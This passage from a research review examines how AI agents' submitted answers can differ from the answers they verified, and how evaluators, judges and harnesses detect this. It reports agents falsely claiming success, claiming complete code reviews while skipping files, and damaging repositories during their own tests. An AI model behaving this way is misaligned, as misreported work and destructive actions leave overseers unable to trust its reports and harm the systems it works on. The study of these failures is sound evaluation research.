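The two versions differ in the order of the fields, the trailing zero, the quotation marks around the cost and the order of the nodes. The order of fields has no meaning in JSON, and 41.50 and 41.5 are the same number. The quotation marks turn the cost into text, which some tasks accept as a number and others don't. The order of the nodes may matter, depending on what the list represents. The table shows the canonical forms for a task that accepts text as a number.

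| What the nodes are | Checked candidate | Submission | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set | cost 41.5, nodes [1,2,3] | cost 41.5, nodes [1,2,3] | Match |
| A one-way route | cost 41.5, nodes [3,1,2] | cost 41.5, nodes [1,2,3] | Mismatch |
| A round trip that can start anywhere | cost 41.5, nodes [1,2,3] | cost 41.5, nodes [1,2,3] | Match |

The round trip is a match because going from 3 to 1 to 2 and back to 3 is the same loop as going from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. Rotating each list so that its smallest node comes first gives [1,2,3] both times.

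The rerun would probably expose the error for the one-way route too. Both routes go from 1 to 2, but the checked route also goes from 3 to 1, while the submitted one goes from 2 to 3. A cost of 41.5 is right for both only if those two steps cost the same.

General-purpose software can do part of this work. In *Same Data, Different Bytes*, Gao and Clark (2026) developed an integrity check for JSON data that ignores differences in serialization, meaning how a program writes data out as text. Their software reads each number as an exact decimal, converts accented letters to a consistent encoding, sorts the fields and writes everything in a standard layout. It then reads the result back to check that no number has changed, and computes a hash. If the layout can't hold a number exactly, the software reports the input as unsupported rather than as a mismatch, much like the "undeterminable" label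 here.

Their rules treat a reordered list, or a number turned into text, as a change, so the two answers above would get different hashes even if the nodes are a set. If these differences don't matter for the task, an evaluator would have to sort the nodes and convert the cost before hashing.

Gao and Clark tested the method on agents that received data through an intermediary and had to compare it with the owner's published record before using it. Six GPT and Claude models each handled 36 data sets three times in every condition. The agents had only general tools in some conditions, an ordinary checksum as well (a short code computed from the text) in others, and the new hash in the rest. The table shows how often they did the right thing.

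| Situation and right response | General tools | Checksum | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent data, written differently: accept it and answer correctly | 18.4% | 28.5% | 98.8% |
| Altered data: reject it, with evidence | 65.9% | 93.8% | 97.4% |
| Owner's record unavailable: say that verification is impossible | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The checksum already ignored field order and spacing, but it changed when the same number appeared in another notation. Claude Opus 5.5 never gave the right response to equivalent data with the checksum, but did so 94.4% of the time with the new hash. The results show that comparing raw text too strictly causes false alarms and that models often act on them. They don't show how often agents' answers vary like this in practice, because Gao and Clark chose the rewritings themselves.

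### Rounding, units and formulas

Two numbers can be close without being equivalent. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, a chemistry simulator printed 2.75065, and the answer options included 2.751 and 2.750. Rounding to three decimals gives 2.751, but some agents cut off the extra digits and chose 2.750. A comparison that allows a difference of 0.001 would accept both. The allowance should be half a unit in the last required digit, here 0.0005, which accepts only 2.751. Trailing zeros need a separate rule if they show how precise a measurement is, as Gao and Clark point out.

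For quantities with units, the canonical form should use the unit the task asks for. A checked length of 1,500 metres matches a submission of "1.5 km", but not a bare "1.5" in a field for metres. If the check printed 1500 and neither its code nor the task gives the unit, the run is undeterminable.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes a scoring program with many rules of this kind. The program compares agents' tool calls and answers with the correct results from simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. It converts units, dates and times to common forms, treats a meeting's attendees as a set, and allows temperatures to differ by one degree. Gurram varied 20 of these choices one at a time, and none changed the agents' overall accuracy of 46.8% by more than 2.7 percentage points.

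Using the wrong reference mattered much more. In 38% of the tasks, the benchmark's stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the question the agent received. Scoring against those lists would have cut accuracy to 27.5%. In a search for mismatches, picking the wrong candidate from the transcript is likewise probably a more serious mistake than using a slightly wrong rounding rule.

Formulas can be equivalent without looking alike. If the check passed on $(x+1)^2$ and the model submitted $x^2+2x+1$, computer algebra software can subtract one from the other and simplify the result to zero to confirm that they are equivalent. But Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether an expression equals zero everywhere if it may contain functions such as sine, exponentials and absolute values.

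Trying random values works well for polynomials. Two different polynomials in $x$ of degree 10 or less agree at no more than 10 points, so a random whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 has at least a 99.999% chance of revealing a difference. Whether two expressions match can also depend on the values the task permits, since $\sqrt{x^2}$ equals $x$ only when $x$ isn't negative.

### When the record is incomplete

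If a check prints only "pass", its output doesn't show which candidate it tested. If the check's code contains the candidate list, as the puzzle's check might, the evaluator can read it in the input of the tool call. If the code uses a variable from an earlier call, the evaluator has to rerun the earlier calls in order and print the variable.

Replaying the calls works only if they give the same results each time. Gurram replayed 10,396 stored tool results and reproduced all of them, apart from forecast dates that depended on the day of the run. But those tools were simulators designed to be repeatable. If a candidate came from a random search with no fixed seed, or from a file that the model later overwrote, replaying the calls may not recover it.

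Better records reduce the need for replay. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes software that creates a signed receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and facts such as prices and dates. If a model claims a tool returned five results and the receipt records three, a program can detect the difference. A hash shows whether someone has altered a saved output, but nobody can recover the output from it, so the harness still has to save the output.

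*Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes an audit in which a fresh process reloads the saved run, recomputes its hashes, repeats the run and logs a reason for any difference. The evaluator adds labels about what the answers mean only after these checks.

Shortened transcripts cause a different problem, because they can omit evidence that the model saw. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found this fault in an experiment with simulated customer-service agents. In some runs, a second model reviewed each change to the database before the software made it. This reviewer received at most the last 20 messages, and only the first 800 characters of each.

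In one run, an order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, past the 800-character cutoff, so the reviewer never received it. The reviewer rejected a valid change five times, the last four on the grounds that the conversation didn't confirm the status. Nearly 60% of the tool results in the shopping tasks were longer than 800 characters. In another run, a length limit cut the record to eight messages, which removed the step where the customer proved their identity.

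A program that searches a shortened transcript for a checked candidate could make the same mistake. If the relevant output is incomplete, the evaluator should label the run undeterminable unless a rerun settles it.

### Why the final answer is not enough

Many evaluations use a language model as a judge and give it only the question and the final answer. Such a judge can't detect a mismatch, however capable it is. Suppose one model checks [0,1,4,9,11] and submits it, while another checks [0,2,7,10,11] and submits [0,1,4,9,11]. Only the second run is a mismatch, but the judge receives the same text for both.

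*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) illustrates the same problem with two runs that give identical answers to a question about a program's code. Only the transcripts show that one agent searched the files and read the relevant one, while the other retrieved nothing.

Even if the judge identifies [0,1,4,9,12] as incorrect, the wrong answer doesn't show whether the model ran no check, ran a weak one, or submitted a different list from the one it had checked.

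An experiment by Gurram shows how many wrong answers can go unnoticed without the tool output. Gurram's software changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, so the agent received data for the wrong city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong answers was 22.1 percentage points higher with the change (74.5% versus 52.4%), according to the scoring program. Three judges saw the answer and a short description of the task, but not the tool output. By their majority vote, the increase was only 2.5 points.

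People with the same limited information did no better. Three annotators labelled 100 of the altered runs, and their majority disagreed with the scoring program on 18. Gurram compared those 18 with the correct tool results, which supported the program in 16 cases and the annotators in none, with two unclear. These figures don't measure mismatches, because an agent that faithfully reports data for the wrong city hasn't committed one. But a judge without the transcript would have just as little chance of noticing that an agent had changed a value after checking it.

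### Comparing an answer with tool output

A simple detector searches the tool output for whatever the model submitted. Elkoussy and Perez tried such a rule on 1,917 runs in which models had to find where a Python project defined a function or class. Their rule required every file path and name in the answer to match something in the files the model had opened.

Refusals pass this rule because they contain no names to look for. When the researchers told the largest model to answer only from files it had read, refusals made up 91.7% of the answers that passed. An answer can also pass if the model opens the wrong file and then names it. For the same reason, searching the transcript for the submitted answer would miss some mismatches. If a model tested and rejected [0,1,4,9,12] but submitted it anyway, the search would find that list in the transcript, so the submission has to be compared with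 the candidate that passed.

Searching for individual numbers can also cause false alarms. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped an answer if it contained a number that was in none of the tool results. Only 24% of the answers it stopped were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers. One reason was that the monitor treated list numbers and parts of dates as results. These percentages are based on crude labels, but the monitor clearly should have checked only the numbers that mattered.

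Trained detectors can handle answers written as ordinary prose. For *ToolHACE* (2026), Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues built a data set of 48,741 examples, each with a question, tool output and an answer. Their label "answer mismatch" means that the tool output contradicts a value or fact in the answer. This is close to a mismatch as defined here, except that the tool output doesn't have to come from a check.

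Most of these examples started as correct answers. To create a contradiction, a language model or a program usually changed the tool output and left the answer unchanged. In one example, the answer gives a colour as red 184, green 147 and blue 115, while the altered output has 95, 72 and 54. The program took its replacement values from other tool calls, so they were often far from the originals. A real copying error may change only one digit, which is probably harder to notice.

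The table gives F1 scores for detecting answer mismatches. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real mismatches it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

| Detector | F1 for flagging the answer | F1 for locating the wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 55.2 | 51.0 |
| Kimi 2.6, with instructions only | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| ModernBERT-large, trained on answers based on retrieved documents | 42.1 | 10.7 |
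| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 92.8 | 71.8 |

The small Qwen model scored 92.8, far better than the much larger general models, but its training and test examples came from the same process. It may have learned to recognise altered tool output as well as contradictions, so its score would probably be lower on real transcripts. The researchers did find and remove other shortcuts. For example, 99% of the examples with one of the other labels had ended with a question beginning "Would you like".

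Ivanov and colleagues also collected ordinary answers from four small models. Of 2,155 answers they classed as faulty, about 300 (14.2%) were answer mismatches. Missing information and unsupported additions were each at least twice as common.

If the submission is structured, as in the node example, a direct comparison is better than any of these detectors. It needs no training and shows which field changed.

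### Comparing a claim with the state of a system

When an agent's job is to change a system, an evaluator can examine that system directly. Im ran 2,160 conversations in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The benchmark scores agents by comparing the final database with the correct one. Im compared this scoring with model judges that read the transcript, and with a rule based only on whether the task calls for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

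The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was consistent but lenient. It gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of conversations, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark marked as failures.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 conversations by hand. They found 53 in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database, including 11 forbidden changes, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. They judged 55 conversations fully correct.

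| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, full transcript | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full transcript | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full transcript and policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Rule with two facts | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

A judge can have the full transcript and still miss what went wrong. Adding the policy made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it also marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

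Im's definition of a forbidden change guaranteed the rule's perfect score on such changes. Im counted a change as forbidden if the annotators judged the decision wrong and the task called for no change, and the rule flags every change that the task doesn't call for. Among all 53 wrong decisions, the rule caught fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol did with the transcript alone. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong contents or at the wrong time. The rule would also miss an agent that checked one refund amount and then paid out another.

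Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task but the system's state shows that it hasn't. Of 9,876 tau2-bench runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those the agent claimed success in its last message. Advani also examined 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps. In each of these, the agent had recorded whether it thought it had succeeded, and in 1,425 (75.8%) it had recorded success.

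Advani trained low-compute classifiers to tell false successes from real ones on tau2-bench, based only on which words and word pairs a transcript contains. AUROC is the probability that a random false success gets a more suspicious score than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. On tasks outside their training data, the classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.83, while the best combination of judge and prompt had 0.64.

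Two other comparisons in the study are unfair to the judges. In one, Advani reports that if each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect detector that flags only 10% of runs can find no more than 22% of the false successes.

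In the AppWorld test, the judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, but every run was a failure. A perfect judge would answer "no" each time and score 0.5, so we can learn little about GPT-4o's ability from its score of 0.54. The classifier scored 0.95 at distinguishing failures the agent reported as successes from failures it admitted. A program could make that distinction by reading the status the agent recorded.

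Advani used the state of the system to label the runs, but the classifiers learn which wording tends to go with false success and don't compare a claim with anything. When trained on airline tasks and tested on shopping tasks, or the reverse, they scored no more than about 0.7. Advani recommends using them to choose which runs a person should review, and suggests checking the system directly when the stakes are high.

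Direct checks can be wrong too. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, examined 10 code fixes that an agent on their own platform had announced as complete. They searched the file named in each announcement for the new protective code, and four of the fixes failed.

Lei and Lei's breakdown suggests that none of the code was missing. In two cases, it was in a different file, and in another it was in a folder that the search didn't cover. In the last, it was in the named file after all, and they couldn't establish why their check had failed it. They didn't run any of the code, so they don't know whether the fixes worked. Ten cases from one platform are too few to estimate how often such announcements are false. The unexplained failure is a good reason to save the exact comparison rule and the files it covered along with every label.

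## How much failure do mismatches explain?

Mismatches probably explain a minority of failures, but no study has measured the share directly. To measure it, a researcher would have to grade every candidate answer that passed a local check, then count the failed runs in which a correct candidate became a wrong submission. The closest studies count related events, such as correct values that a model saw but didn't use, or tool results it ignored. Some of their figures are shares of all runs and others are shares of failures, so they can't be averaged.

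### Right values that agents saw but didn't submit

The closest measurement comes from *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, in which agents answered questions about water chemistry using a simulator called PHREEQC. Each of the 158 multiple-choice questions is about the outcome of an experiment, usually a quantity such as the acidity after a reaction. In the numerical questions, the wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit, so an agent has to run the simulation. Without the simulator, no model got more than 46.2% right.

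The researchers varied how the simulator's output reached the agent. In one arrangement, the harness pasted the full report into the conversation, cutting the middle if it was longer than 100,000 characters. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and opened the lines it wanted. Both arrangements used the same tools and step limit.

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations the agents had set up. For the 137 questions with numerical answers, they checked whether any of the agent's simulations had printed the right value, whether that value had reached the agent, and whether the agent had chosen it.

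| Model | Delivery | Simulation printed the right value | Agent saw it, if printed | Agent chose it, if seen | Saw it but answered wrongly, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Full report | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Table of contents | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Full report | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 10.0% |
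| GPT-5.1 | Full report | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Table of contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Table of contents | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 1.7% |

The last column is calculated from the three before it. For GPT-5.2 with a table of contents, it is 0.625 × 0.907 × (1 − 0.824), or about 10%. That model got 42% of all the questions wrong in this setup, so in roughly a quarter of its errors it saw the right value and answered with another. That share is about 30% for GPT-5.4, 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15% for GPT-5.1. With the full report, it is under 10% for all three GPT models. These shares are rough because the error rates cover all 158 questions, while the table covers only the numerical ones. In most of the other errors, the agent had never computed the right value.

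A separate reading of the transcripts, done before this analysis, gives a similar figure. The expert who wrote the questions read 55 of GPT-5.4's errors with the table of contents. In 12 of them (22%), the right value was in the agent's output but the agent didn't use it. In 33, the agent confidently set up the wrong simulation.

The table of contents made this failure more common because it let agents skip the report. An agent can ask PHREEQC to write chosen quantities to a second file, which gives them to more digits than the report does. The three GPT models did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs and usually read the second file instead. They then had to round the longer number to match an option, but they often just cut off the extra digits, as in the earlier example of 2.75065. When rounding and cutting gave different options, GPT-5.2 chose the cut-off value in 26 of 35 cases,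 GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 1 of 35.

To confirm that how the report was delivered caused errors, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2's runs just after their first successful simulation and continued each one twice, once with the full report and once with the table of contents. Over three repeats of 131 questions, the agent got 280 of 393 right with the full report and 243 of 393 with the table of contents, a difference of 9.4 percentage points. An instruction to round correctly did not help. When told to answer from the report, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 chose the right value in about 99% of the cases where they had seen it.

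This measure includes some failures that aren't mismatches, because an agent "saw" a value if it appeared anywhere in the output it received, even if the agent had not recognised it as the answer or tested it. It also omits mismatches in which an agent obtained one wrong value and submitted another. Small slips are unusually harmful on these questions, because there is always a neighbouring option to pick by mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended thinking and the GPT models ran at their default settings, so agents that reason at length might do better.

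### Ignored and misread tool results

Outside chemistry, *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often models ignore a tool's result altogether. Its 750 questions cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, and all require a tool. Each tool returns a made-up value that contradicts what a model has probably memorised, so the answer shows which value the model used. A simple program and two language-model judges labelled every run by majority vote.

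Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the tool's result on between 0.67% and 5.48% of all the questions that needed a tool, including those where the model never called one. The other two, both older Llama 3.1 models, ignored it on 11.17% (the larger model) and 30.43% (the smaller). For the 17 models, ignored results made up about 3% to 26% of each model's failures on these questions. Grok 4.3, the best performer, failed on 13.67% of the questions and ignored the result on 1.74%, which is about one failure in eight. It failed far more often by not calling the tool at all.

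The rate also depends on how plausible the memorised value is. According to Soni's poster on the benchmark, the median model ignored 12.24% of results in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. The finance questions ask about share prices and company valuations, and a model is likely to have memorised old figures for these. Both medians are probably too high because they come from the program alone, which missed some faithful answers that were worded differently.

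In this benchmark, the model makes one tool call and then answers without testing anything, so there is nothing like a local check. The tool also returns false information about the real world, and a model that rejects a false share price is using judgement that could be useful elsewhere. The results do show that most recent models rarely ignore a clear tool result when the question is short.

Longer tasks leave more room to mishandle data. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that required several real services, such as maps, databases and code repositories. An automatic diagnosis assigned one main cause to each of roughly 6,900 failures. In 7.6% of them, the model misread what a tool had returned ("response misparsing"), and in another 12.0% it combined the results incorrectly ("faulty synthesis"). Stopping too early was more common than either,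 at 18.7%.

Unlike Soni's, these percentages are shares of failures. The 20 models made 20,000 runs, so misread responses caused about 2.6% of all runs to fail, and faulty synthesis about 4.1%. A run labelled "misparsing" could have gone wrong at an early step, before the model had an answer to submit. The faulty synthesis category is broader still, because it includes bad reasoning about data the model read correctly.

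Faulty synthesis makes up a larger share of failures in some newer models, accounting for 25.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures compared with 8.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The older model more often stopped before it had collected everything. Bandi and colleagues suggest that newer agents persist through the whole task but then combine or report their findings incorrectly. If so, mismatches could account for more of the remaining failures as models improve at the steps before the answer.

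### When the submission matched but the check was weak

The main rival explanation is that the check passed a wrong answer and the model submitted it unchanged. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026) examined this using 17 tasks from finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch or vibrate. Six models each attempted every task five times in each of two harnesses.

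The simpler harness accepted a submission only if the model's latest test program had finished without an error, but 146 of the 501 submissions it accepted (29%) failed the independent grader. In the other harness, a general coding framework called OpenHands, 103 of about 425 submissions failed (24%). The simpler harness checked the last program run, not the submitted code, so a model could in principle test one version and submit another. A program can also finish without an error because it tested nothing.

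Three language-model judges read all 249 failed runs and labelled what had gone wrong with the agent's checks. A run could have several labels. In 73.1% of runs, the tests didn't cover the conditions that mattered. In 70.3%, the agent relied on generic checks, which a wrong calculation can also pass. In 28.5%, the test shared an error with the code. If a model misunderstands a formula, it may use the same wrong formula to work out what the code should return, and the two will agree. The judges also labelled changes made after the last test, which make the check stale, but these were less common than poor coverage or generic checks.

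The 73.1% figure is less informative than it looks, because tests that pass wrong code must have missed something. The judges could also see the correct solution and the inputs on which the code had failed. Nobody labelled the successful runs, many of which may have had equally thin tests. The judges disagreed on at least one label in 145 of the 249 runs, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, settled those disagreements. The shared errors are more informative, because more tests by the same model may not fix them.

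Another part of the study shows that writing correct code and writing good tests are separate skills. Hamdi and colleagues asked 15 models to write tests without running anything, and counted a test as successful if it accepted the correct solution and rejected the prepared faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best code, with 87.1% of its attempts correct, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best tests, with 82.6% succeeding.

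Agents tend to test their work on examples it already handles. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked agents to write programs that judge other people's solutions, and examined 16 of these programs that contained unjustified restrictions. In eight, the agent's own tests used only solutions that the restriction allowed, so more tests of the same sort would also have passed. One agent fixed technical faults until its tests gave the expected results, but never tried a solution that edited the kind of file its program wrongly excluded.

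An agent can also miss an error and then build on it. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) had ten coding agents develop software features in stages, each on top of the agent's earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, and the agents never saw the results. They passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the finished feature worked in only 28.5% of cases. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents broke working behaviour far less often. When a feature's new behaviour worked, they had broken its earlier behaviour in 3.3% of cases.

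An agent's claim that it has checked everything is also unreliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. The paper also cites an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

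### Comparing the two explanations in the same runs

Luo and colleagues graded both the first complete candidate and the final result on terminal tasks, which allows a rough comparison. GPT-5.5's first candidate was wrong in about 51% of runs. Its checks caught half of those errors, and it repaired three quarters of the ones it caught. Of all runs, 21% failed, including about 6% with errors that the model found but couldn't fix. The other 15 percentage points must be mainly errors that its checks never caught, plus any runs in which a correct candidate later became wrong.

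Luo and colleagues measured how often a correct first candidate became a wrong final result in nine versions of three smaller Qwen models. In the three versions they had trained to verify and repair their work, this happened in fewer than 2% of runs. Those versions failed in 37% to 64% of runs, so these changes explain at most about 5% of their failures.

That is probably the best available limit on harmful mismatches in terminal work. It is inflated because it counts every correct candidate that went wrong, even if no check had passed on it. But it also misses runs in which the agent got a later version right and then broke it, which lowers it. These three models had been trained to check and repair their work, so other models may spoil more correct candidates.

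The evidence so far suggests that weak checks explain more failures than mismatches do in coding and terminal work. In those tasks, the agent submits files and seldom has to retype them, and its tests rarely cover everything the grader tests. Mismatches could be the more common cause in a task with a long typed answer and a complete check, such as the number puzzle with a list of 500 numbers instead of five, but none of these studies tested a task like that.

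### What a second checker changes

If weak checks cause many failures, a separate checker should help. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of organising verification, using seven coding models and about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In four designs, a second model called a critic examined the finished work. The critic began with a fresh context, ran its own tests in the same workspace and returned its findings, but couldn't change anything. All four gave it the task and the agent's changes, and two also gave it a record of the agent's steps.

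The four critic designs raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench. They added at most 25% to the cost, partly because the critic was a cheap model. In eight other designs, the harness prompted the agent to recheck its own work at or near the end. The best of these gained 6.0 and 6.2 points but cost about one and a half times as much as running without extra verification, and several others barely helped. Zhang and colleagues chose some tasks because those tasks left room for improvement, so the gains could be smaller on a full benchmark.

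In one of their examples, the agent had to translate a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. Its version passed the agent's own tests of valid and invalid transactions. The critic then tried a subtraction with a negative result. The Python program wrote a minus sign that the COBOL program would have left out, which broke the required record format. The agent confirmed the problem, fixed it and passed the grader. Without the critic, the agent would have submitted the same code it had tested, so the problem was a weak check rather than a mismatch.

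A critic could also catch mismatches, because it examines the final work. Zhang and colleagues describe two runs in which the agent's own checks damaged its work. In both, the task was to set up a system that publishes files from a code repository. One agent pushed test content to the live branches and left it there. The other deleted the repository to prepare a further test, which removed a script the system needed, and its attempt to rebuild everything failed. A final test by someone else might have exposed either problem. The accuracy gains don't show how many of the repaired runs had mismatches like these.

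Hamdi and colleagues also tried having one agent write the code and another write tests from the task description without seeing the source. Only the tester could approve a submission. The best pairing of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had an estimated 88.8% chance of succeeding three times in a row on a task, compared with 77.1% for Claude Opus 5 working alone in the simple harness. But neither Fable 5.1 nor Astra had worked alone in that harness, so the improvement may come from stronger models rather than the division of labour. The experiment on critics is better evidence because it compared each model with itself.

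In both studies, the second model tested the first model's work rather than solving the task again. Solving it again could expose a misread question, which a test based on the same misreading would not, but it would take much more compute.

### How mismatches affect a score

Suppose a model has one candidate answer for each of 200 tasks, and all of them pass its tool check, but only 150 are correct. If it changes 12 of the correct answers to wrong ones before submitting and fixes none of the wrong ones, it submits 138 correct answers and scores 69% instead of 75%. Of its 62 failures, 12 (19%) come from mismatches and 50 from checks that passed a wrong answer.

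More generally, let $a$ be the share of checked candidates that are correct, $h$ the share of correct ones that the model turns into wrong submissions, and $g$ the share of wrong ones that it replaces with right answers. Then

$$\text{score} = a(1-h) + (1-a)g.$$

In the example, $a = 0.75$, $h = 0.08$ and $g = 0$. If the model had also replaced 12 of the 50 wrong candidates with right answers, $g$ would be 0.24 and the score would return to 75%. No one could then tell from the score that 24 submissions differed from what the model had checked.

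The share of failures that mismatches explain depends heavily on how good the check is. The table keeps $h$ at 8% and $g$ at zero.

| Passed candidates that are correct | Score after mismatches | Failures due to mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48% | 8% |
| 75% | 69% | 19% |
| 95% | 87% | 60% |

The first row uses roughly the average that Luo and colleagues found for terminal agents. In that row, even a fairly high rate of mismatches would cause only a small share of failures. When the check is nearly complete, as in many mathematical puzzles, the same rate would cause most failures. A low share in coding tasks therefore doesn't imply a low share elsewhere, and improving the checks would increase the share of failures caused by mismatches even if mismatches became no more frequent.

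A 6-point loss is also easy to miss when comparing scores from separate runs. With 200 tasks, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 4.5 points from chance alone. An evaluator who grades both the checked candidates and the submissions from the same run can see exactly which 12 answers changed.

### Which answer should count?

Most benchmarks score only the submission, which is reasonable because the person who asked the question receives nothing else and usually has no answer key. A model that finds the right answer among several but submits another has not helped them. In Hamdi and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of getting a task right at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of getting it right all three times. Someone who had all three attempts wouldn't necessarily know which to trust.

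Giving credit for a correct answer anywhere in the transcript would also be easy to exploit. For the number puzzle, a three-line program can print all 1,287 possible lists, 22 of which are correct. A scorer that searched the transcript for a correct list would then pass a model that hadn't solved the puzzle. Scoring only the final answer avoids this. It also lets different methods earn the same credit, which is why Bandi and colleagues use only the final answer to decide whether a model has passed.

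The case for a second number is that the submission alone can misrepresent what the model found. In the simulator study, for example, Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.0% with the full report. In 40 of the 158 runs, it gave its answer in a chat message and never wrote it to the required file, so the harness counted those runs as wrong. It was right in 79 of the 85 runs where it used the file. If the chat answers were equally accurate, which nobody checked, the model found the right answer in about 73% of runs.

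A mismatch can also raise a score. GPT-5.1 scored 65.8% with the full report, although its simulations had printed the right value for only 52.6% of the numerical questions. When its result matched none of the options, it tended to pick the nearest and was right about a third of the time, so its score included a fair number of lucky guesses.

These mismatches matter most when a test is meant to find the limit of a model's ability. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer system before deciding what safeguards to build. The model works out the right password, confirms that it opens the system, and then mistypes it in the answer field. A score of zero would badly understate what the model can do, because someone misusing it could read the password in the tool output or run the model again. In such a test, the developer should give more weight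 to what the model found than to what it submitted.

Comparisons over time have a similar problem. If a developer repairs the submission step and the score in the earlier example rises from 69% to 75%, the new model may seem better at the task. If the developer reports scores for both the checked candidates and the submitted answers, readers can see that the candidates were just as good before the repair.

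A sensible second number would be the grade of the candidate that passed the model's last local check, with that rule fixed before anyone sees the results. This rule excludes the program that prints every possible list, because the model must single out one candidate by testing it. It is also practical in many settings. Luo and colleagues rebuilt and graded 98% of the intermediate states they tried to replay. In the example, the developer would report 69% for submissions and 75% for checked candidates.

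Even the higher figure can underestimate a model's ability, because it leaves out correct answers that the model found but never tested and correct answers that a faulty test rejected. A developer who needs an upper limit would have to grade those too, and should then report answers the model had singled out separately from answers that merely appeared somewhere in the run.

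## How can the checked answer be made the submitted answer?

A developer who finds mismatches can ask the model to be more careful or change the harness to prevent mismatched answers from being submitted. The table lists five remedies from loosest to strictest, none of which fixes a weak check.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to reread its answer | Slips that the model notices | Slips that it overlooks |
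| Rerun the check on the parsed submission | Any submission that fails the check, whatever damaged it | Untested answers that also pass |
| Submit a stored file or variable by reference | Retyping errors | Wrong names, and changes to the stored object after the check |
| Compare hashes of the checked and submitted answers | Every difference that matters under the task's rules | Refusals of different answers that were right |
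| Freeze the files after the last passing check | Late changes | Damage that the check itself did to the files |

### Asking the model to look again

*When Tools Lie* tested a compulsory second look. Software falsified one tool result per run on a set of 31 mathematics problems. After the model's first submission, the harness prompted it to check its reasoning, tool use and answer, and then submit again. Accuracy on the affected problems was 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 without this prompt, and 100% for both with it. When the second look was optional, through a verifier the model could call, accuracy was 79% to 85%. Models called the verifier in 7 of 54 runs in one version of the optional setup and 19 of 55 in the other.

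The problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and the false result appeared only once, so a model that repeated the call received the true value. The fault was also a false tool result, not a difference between the checked and submitted answers. In coding, the gains are smaller. Zhang and colleagues found that asking agents to inspect their changes before finishing raised average accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Rejecting the work with an automated message and telling the agent to continue raised it by 4.0 and 5.3 points, but at a much higher cost.

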